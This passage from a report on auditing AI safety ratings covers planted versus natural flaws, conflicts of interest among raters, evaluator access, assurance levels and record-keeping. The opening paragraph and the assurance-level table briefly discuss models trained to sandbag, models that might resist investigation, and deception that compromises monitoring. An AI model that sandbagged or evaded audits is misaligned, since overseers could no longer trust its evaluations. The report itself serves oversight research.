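The main objection is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to detect than those that emerge more diffusely. Taylor and colleagues give a reason why planted behaviours may be harder to detect. They trained sandbagging directly into their models, so the models never had to reason about it in writing, where an investigator might have read it. A model that developed sandbagging by itself might reason about it in writing,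 or it might adapt to resist the investigation.

The objection matters most when an auditor uses planted flaws to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose a vendor finds seven of ten planted flaws and 14 natural ones in the same model. If both kinds are equally likely to be found, the model has about 14 / 0.7 = 20 natural flaws, and the vendor missed about six. If natural flaws are half as likely to be found, the model has about 14 / 0.35 = 40, and the vendor missed about 26.

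Testers can partly address the concern that planted flaws differ from natural ones by planting flaws in several ways and reporting the results separately. AuditBench's range of 22.2% to 51.3% shows variation that a single average would hide, though results for natural flaws could still fall outside it. Some methods also find natural flaws. Anthropic used its broad-search agent on Claude 4 and found behaviours it later described in the system card, but nobody knows how many the agent missed.

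The objection that natural flaws may look different from planted ones is also weaker when a vendor does poorly than when it does well. A vendor that gives top grades to models with serious planted flaws has a real gap in its testing even if natural flaws do look different, but finding every planted flaw shows only that it can find flaws of that kind.

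## Who pays for ratings, who gets access, and what records are kept

A rater that can find a planted flaw may still have a reason not to report real ones, because the developer may be paying for the rating or deciding who gets early access to its next model.

### How payment can bend a rating

The simplest conflict of interest arises when the rated company pays the rater, because the rater may lose a client if it gives a harsh rating. Bond issuers pay S&P and most other large credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds.

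A company that can choose among raters can get an inflated score even if every rater is honest. Suppose three raters test the same model, their errors are independent, each has a standard error of two points, and the developer publishes only the best result. The published score will be about 1.7 points too high on average, because of the winner's curse. Raters that notice which results get published also have a reason to become lenient.

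A vendor that sells protection for AI models benefits if models look unsafe without it. A vendor that sells services to the companies it rates may instead favor them, as when ISS gave companies extra credit if their directors took its courses. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

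These conflicts distort ratings in different ways. A vendor that doubles every model's reported failure rate misleads buyers about the danger but leaves the ranking unchanged, so an auditor has to check the absolute scores, for example against human labels. A rater that favours its clients changes the ranking.

### Credit ratings and the defence of reputation

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite two studies of payment conflicts in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency that judged the same kind of securities built from pools of debt. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an issuer-paid agency's ratings with an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies.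 The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Different methods alone would not easily explain this pattern, though large clients may differ from small ones in other ways.

Defenders of issuer-paid ratings reply that an agency depends on its reputation, since investors would ignore one that sold good grades. This restrains a rater only if:

gain from leniency < chance of exposure × loss if exposed

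Suppose a lenient rating wins the rater a contract worth $500,000. To deter the rater, the loss from exposure must exceed $1 million if the chance of exposure is 50%, and $10 million if the chance is 5%.

S&P's record partly supports the defence of issuer-paid ratings. Issuers pay for its company ratings, yet those ratings rank companies well by default risk. Most clients provide only a small share of the agency's income, and defaults eventually expose its mistakes. The defence is weaker for structured finance, where a few banks arranged much of the business and AAA-rated securities defaulted about ten times as often as AAA-rated companies. Payment may not explain the whole difference, because these securities were also harder to model.

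AI raters, like raters of structured finance, have few large clients, and serious failures may be too rare to expose a lenient rater. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit because there are few leading developers.

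In 2008, the large credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for ratings upfront. A fixed upfront fee makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a bad grade, but it helps only a little because the issuer can still choose another agency next time.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested whether auditors become more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose or pay them. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's licence for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably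 invented some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The old rules continued to apply to 240 of them, and the other 233 had new ones:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
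4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings is enough to make repeated cheating risky. An auditor who invented ten readings had about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) that the colleges would repeat at least one of them.

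Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The new rules reduced false reports by 23 percentage points, or 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

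The results also count against the argument that concern for their reputation keeps auditors honest. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. Duflo and colleagues point out that when plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency can win an auditor more business.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015.

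A similar system for AI could assign raters to models at random, pay the raters from a levy on developers, and have another tester re-run a fifth of the published tests. The re-run would have to use the same model version, and people would have to check some of the judge model's labels. The re-run would catch invented or selectively reported scores, but it would miss dangers that the original tests did not cover.

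Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and business customers, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well these options work. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk, though mainly for the losses they would have to cover.

### Who funds AI raters

Gray Swan funds its tracker itself, but its named users include OpenAI and Anthropic, which did well in its reward-hacking test. Those companies may simply have trained better-behaved agents. An auditor could investigate by comparing Gray Swan's scores with those of a rater that has no developers as clients:

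client bias = average score gap for clients − average score gap for non-clients

The score gap is Gray Swan's score minus the other rater's. Suppose clients average 90 with Gray Swan and 84 with the other rater, while non-clients average 70 and 68. The gap is 6 points for clients and 2 for non-clients, so the client bias is 4 points. Subtracting the non-clients' gap removes any general difference in strictness, but the comparison only works if both raters test the same behaviour, and with so few developers the 4 points could be due to chance.

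Partners can also influence what a rating covers. Artificial Analysis developed a list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, supported by more than 20 other organisations. Its index starts with the harms that these partners considered most serious. NVIDIA and Microsoft develop models, while Cisco and Gray Swan, which also contributed, sell security products. The partners' role may affect which weaknesses count, but it does not let them change a model's score.

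Evaluators that take no money from developers may still depend on them for access. METR disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it receives free computing power and works with unreleased models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at those companies. Anthropic gave the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access as an evaluator. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools, and the companies did not mention this potential conflict in their press releases.

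The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 that asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have voluntarily adopted it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard does not cover pending job offers or past consulting, and cannot stop an evaluator from worrying about future access. He also argues that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

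Many of the forum's members have received money from donors associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned about catastrophic risks from AI (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the movement. Such ties could bias an evaluator for or against AI developers, since a donor may worry about AI and also own shares in an AI company. Excluding everyone with ties would be difficult because the field is small and many people with the right skills have worked for developers or alongside their staff.

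### What developers let outsiders see

The developer usually decides who may test an unreleased model, for how long and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. For example, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio got four, according to its AEF-1 disclosure, which NPR reported. AEF-1 suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

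The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about outside testing in 2025, and found no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. These are the terms for the other five:

| Developer and model | Deepest access to the model | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release version | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
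| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Version without safety training or filters | Testers for the released model, but OpenAI has to approve reports on pre-release tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | API with safety filters off | Google's own staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Version without safety training or filters | Testers, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Version without safety training or filters | Testers, once the model is released |

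If a developer can block or edit reports, the published findings may be more favourable than the full set. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding. A developer could then no longer pass by withholding information.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and said it expected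 to deepen the arrangement over time.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much an auditor was able to check:

| Level | Typical length | Access | Checks it permits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Running private tests and finding basic failures in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled prompting; deliberate concealment |
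| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of training and testing logs, incident records and staff interviews | Repeating some of the developer's tests, looking for sandbagging, and confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models' internals, training data and internal messages about safety | Following major decisions as they happen and finding large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
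| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections as well | Detecting deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion |

A vendor that uses only a public API has less access than AAL-1 provides. It can send prompts and measure the model's responses, but it cannot see how many versions the developer tested in private. An AAL-2 auditor could look for selective reporting of those tests. Comparing a forecast with behaviour after release would probably require AAL-3, which includes continuous monitoring of models in use.

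In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. SecureBio had four days, well short of the few weeks typical of AAL-1.

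The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Auditing all eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison at AAL-2 would therefore cost at least $8 million. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from greater demand for audits. The levels are still useful for comparing what different auditors could have found.

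### Rules on ratings and audits

US rules on credit ratings come closest to what an auditor of AI ratings needs. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-7 requires registered agencies to publish their rating histories free of charge, including upgrades, downgrades and withdrawals. An agency may wait 12 months before publishing a change if the issuer paid for the rating, and 24 months otherwise. Agencies must keep withdrawn ratings in the published history for at least 15 years, which reduces survivorship bias. The rule covers only ratings of creditworthiness.

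Since July 2026, an EU regulation has required commercial ESG raters to obtain authorisation and publish information about their methods, and has restricted them from selling consulting through the same company. Published methods would help an auditor understand a change like Refinitiv's, but the auditor would still need the original scores to measure its effect. The regulation covers ratings of companies, financial products and public bodies, so it does not apply to ratings of AI models.

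AI rules focus on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report how involved outside evaluators were in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about those risks. That ban could apply to a developer's rating of its own model, but not to a security vendor's rating of another company's model.

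Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. NPR reported in late September 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. A week later, CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described California as one of many governments that want mandatory audits.

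General laws against deceptive marketing may apply to a security vendor's false claims, but none of the rules described here requires the vendor to keep a record of its past AI safety ratings. A state audit law would fill this gap only if it covered raters as well as developers.

### The record a rater would have to keep

A rater does not have to wait for a law to make its track record auditable. It could keep a public file with entries like these invented ones:

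| Record | Example | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original score and date | 93.2%, published 4 January 2027 | Compare the score with later events |
| Exact model version and settings | Model X, version of 12 December, temperature 0.7, filters off | Re-run the test on the same system |
| Retired models | Withdrawn 9 May 2027 and replaced by a newer model | Keep the model in the sample until that date |
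| Changes of method | 200 new attacks from 1 March, with scores on both the old and new tests | Separate changes in the test from changes in the model |
| Number of attempts | Seven versions tested, one score published | Correct for the winner's curse |
| Prediction | 40 harmful replies per 100,000 from January to March, likely range 20 to 80 | Compare the forecast with the observed rate |
| Payment and access | No fee from the developer, 15 days of API access | Look for bias towards clients |

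If the rater finds a mistake, it should add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place. The prediction also needs a definition of a harmful reply, and someone other than the rater needs to count the harmful replies.

Some of the evidence, such as the prompts, may have to stay secret. The rater can still publish a cryptographic hash of the file containing it, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. If the rater later shows an auditor the file, the auditor can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed, since changing even one score would almost certainly produce a different hash.

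A hash cannot show that the rater scored honestly. A dishonest rater could also prepare several files with different predictions, publish a hash for each, and later reveal only the file that turned out best. To prevent this, raters could number their files and deposit each one with an outside archive on the day they publish the rating.
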